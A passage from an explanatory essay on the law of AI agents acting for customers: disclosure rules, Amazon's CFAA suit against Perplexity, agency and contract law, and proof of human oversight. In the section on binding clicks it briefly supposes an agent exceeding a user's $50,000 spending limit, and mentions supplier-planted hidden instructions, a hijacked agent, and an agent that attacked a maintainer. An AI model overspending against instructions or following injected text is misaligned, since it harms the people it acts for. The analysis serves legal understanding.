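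If Marta's agent emails a supplier's sales manager to negotiate a price, its provider should therefore have designed it to disclose that it is AI. But the Commission excludes communication between machines, so Article 50 probably doesn't cover the agent clicking "accept" on the procurement website, even though the sales manager later reads Marta's name in the log.

California's bot law, in force since 2019, defines a bot as an automated account on which all or substantially all the actions or posts are "not the result of a person". It prohibits using a bot online to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity, if the aim is to deceive them about the content of the message in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses that they are using a bot avoids liability. The law applies to whoever uses the bot and places no duty on the platform.

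An agent acting for a named customer will often fall outside this definition. Marta uses her account herself, so much of its activity is hers, and she could argue that the agent's purchases also resulted from her instructions. A genuine paid order may not deceive anyone about its content either. The law fits much better when a seller runs automated accounts that pose as satisfied customers, or a campaign runs accounts that pose as local voters.

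Newer state laws have similar limits. California's companion chatbot law applies to those who offer chatbots that can meet a user's social needs, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. A 2025 Maine law covers businesses whose chatbots could make consumers think they are talking to a person. Neither law requires a consumer's own agent to identify itself to a business.

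### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Amazon has tried to enforce such a requirement in court. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet, whose Assistant can shop on Amazon through a customer's account. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the Assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the customer's browser to carry out. Amazon therefore receives requests only from the customer's browser.

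Amazon (2025) wrote in a letter of 31 October 2025 that Perplexity had agreed to keep AI agents out of the store until the two companies reached terms, but had then sent them back without telling Amazon. Amazon also accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as Google Chrome, according to CX Dive. Perplexity had declined to add a line of identification that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant.

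Amazon sued Perplexity in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. It argued that Perplexity needed Amazon's permission to enter its systems. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and payment details at checkout. It also said that customers' credentials stayed on their devices and that Amazon was "more interested in serving you ads" (Insurance Journal, 2025).

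The case has gone through four main steps since then:

- **9 March 2026.** The district court granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. It held that Amazon was likely to win because Amazon had not authorised the access, regardless of whether its customers had, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The injunction never took effect, because the courts put it on hold during the appeal, as Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026) report.
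- **4 August.** The Ninth Circuit appeals court cancelled the injunction. It reasoned that the CFAA punishes a person who accesses a computer, and that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The customer was therefore the one accessing Amazon.
- **10 September.** The appeals court rejected Amazon's request to reconsider, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).
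- **21 September.** Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. It accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, as Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports.

The amended complaint is the latest reported step as of December 2026. The case is back in the district court, which has not reached a final judgment. The accusation about the servers could matter because the appeals court relied on its understanding that Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. The judges also limited their ruling to these facts and wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI".

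Meanwhile, in September, Amazon began using technical blocks to stop another agent, Meta's Muse, from shopping in its store, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon told customers in a popup that an unauthorised agent violated conditions they had agreed to. Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta had said at launch that Muse can use passwords without seeing them.

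### Does a customer's permission suffice?

The appeals court didn't decide whose permission Perplexity needed, because it had already found that Perplexity wasn't accessing Amazon's computers. In an earlier case, about a company that used Facebook members' accounts with their consent, the same court held that the company needed permission from both the members and Facebook. That ruling still stands, and it could apply to an agent that runs on its provider's own servers, as many now do.

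The lawyer Zefang Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, argues that courts should ask whom an agent is acting for, not where the software runs. An agent doing what its user asked would inherit the user's right of access, and the site would have to show that the provider was using the session for its own purposes. For example, if Marta sends an agent to buy printer paper, the agent may do what that purchase requires. If its provider also uses her login to collect prices for a market report, the provider is no longer acting for her.

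Wu bases this on the ordinary legal rules for acting on someone else's behalf. An account holder's rights extend to whoever runs an errand for them, but only as far as the errand requires. Wu also relies on a 2021 Supreme Court ruling that a police officer who was entitled to search a database did not violate the CFAA by searching it for an improper purpose. Wu thinks choosing a forbidden tool is similar, since the customer was entitled to enter. Wu also argues that a presumption would give people fair notice of what the CFAA forbids, which they need because it is a criminal law. The appeals court was similarly concerned that Amazon's reading could expose customers themselves to prosecution for using an assistant.

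Website owners have a reasonable case too. Eric Goldman, a law professor commenting on McCarthy (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, notes that Amazon had stated its wishes clearly and asks why the law shouldn't support them. Sites need to be able to block hostile software. But Goldman expects sites to claim more control than they need, and people can't study the terms of every site they visit. Wu adds that Amazon's own "Buy for Me" feature makes purchases on other retailers' websites.

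Sites can still refuse agents under the ruling, because the court said in a footnote that Amazon could regulate access through its terms of service. Such terms can be effective. In an earlier dispute with LinkedIn, the data company hiQ won its CFAA argument on appeal, but a lower court then found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ.

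A customer's permission is a good reason to let an agent buy paper, since the purchase mostly concerns the customer and the shop. It is a weaker reason to let the agent answer a survey or vote in a poll meant for people, because other people rely on the results. Wu's presumption could keep the customer's agent from being treated as a hacker even if the site's terms excluded its vote. But those terms bind the customer, so the obvious penalty is to close the customer's account, and the site would have to detect the agent before it could do that.

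### Who is bound when an agent clicks "I approve"?

Agency law determines when the acts of one person, called the agent, bind another. An AI agent isn't an agent in this sense, because the law doesn't recognise it as a person who can hold rights or owe duties. The American Law Institute's summary of agency law, which Wu cites, treats programs as instruments of the people who use them. When Marta's AI agent clicks "I approve", a court would normally start by treating the click as hers.

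The company that employs Marta will usually be the one that owes the money, since she buys on its behalf. Suppose her AI agent accepts a quote for $60,000:

- If the company lets her spend up to $100,000, she has actual authority, and the company is bound.
- If her limit is $50,000 but the company has presented her to suppliers as its purchasing manager, the supplier can probably rely on her apparent authority. The company is still bound, although it may discipline her.
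- If she had no authority at all but the company knowingly accepts the goods, it ratifies the purchase and becomes bound.

Marta need not have read the quote in any of these cases. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, software acting for the parties can form a contract even if no individual was aware of what it did or reviewed the terms.

The same reasoning probably applies if she told the AI agent to spend no more than $50,000 and it ignored her. The supplier saw an acceptance from her account and couldn't have known about the instruction, while her company chose the software. A court would be unlikely to enforce the order if the supplier had planted hidden instructions to obtain it. A stranger's attack is harder to judge. The same US statute attributes an electronic act to someone only if it was that person's act, and courts have rarely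 had to decide what this means for a hijacked AI agent.

The law often holds people responsible for reasons other than having made the decision. An employer pays for harm that its staff negligently cause at work, even if no manager knew about it, because it profits from the work and is well placed to prevent or insure against the harm. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice about fares and rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Since January 2026, California has barred companies that develop or use AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

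This works less well for laws about what a person knew or intended. The law firm Shumaker says courts may have to decide whose intent is behind an AI agent's act. If an AI agent approves a false invoice that Marta never saw, her company may have to pay it, but a prosecutor would struggle to show that she knowingly approved a fraud.

An oversight rule has a similar problem. Marta can be responsible for a payment she didn't decide to make. A company that needs to know whether a second person examined a payment can't find out from a contract that makes her answerable for everything her account does.

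### Detailed rules or liability alone?

Lawmakers could specify how organisations must prove a human decision, or they could simply make someone pay when a false approval causes harm.

Payment law shows that detailed rules are possible. A similar rule for biometric matches could require each guard to confirm the match on a device that no agent can operate, and require the log to include what the screen showed. Companies would know in advance what they had to do. Such rules would also protect signals that liability protects poorly. For example, if agents distort a public consultation, a resident may be unable to sue because they can't prove a personal loss.

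Liability also depends on evidence that may be gone by the time of a lawsuit. HaystackID, which handles electronic evidence for lawyers, notes that records of an agent's work can be split between the user's device, the user's account and the AI provider's systems. At Bashi AI, the most useful evidence was in session files that the software deleted after about 30 days. Matplotlib's maintainer would have had to identify the operator of the agent that attacked him before he could sue.

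Supporters of liability alone can reply that technical rules become outdated. Texted codes were a sensible way to prove that someone had their phone before agents could read people's messages. Required devices also exclude some people, and a company that has bought the approved device may stop asking whether its staff read what they approve. If the company has to pay for false approvals, it has a reason to find out what works and to change its methods when agents improve.

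Liability may wrongly fall on whoever is easiest to blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who takes the blame for an automated system they had little power to control. An employee who must approve 500 requests a day is in roughly that position. The organisation that set the workload should bear most of the responsibility, since it decided how much time the employee had for each request.

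Governments are still mostly discussing the principle of human control. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The proposed agreement would cover human oversight and independent checks, but his call does not specify how to show that a human acted. One country could accept a name in a log while another required a signature from a secure device, and both could claim to comply.

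A workable compromise might follow the payment directive, under which a bank that doesn't require strong authentication generally bears the loss. A law on oversight could likewise state what must be proved, such as that two people separately examined a match, and make the organisation prove it. Regulators could publish a list of methods that normally count as proof and revise it as agents improve. A stadium that had kept only two account names would then need other evidence that two guards had looked at the pictures.
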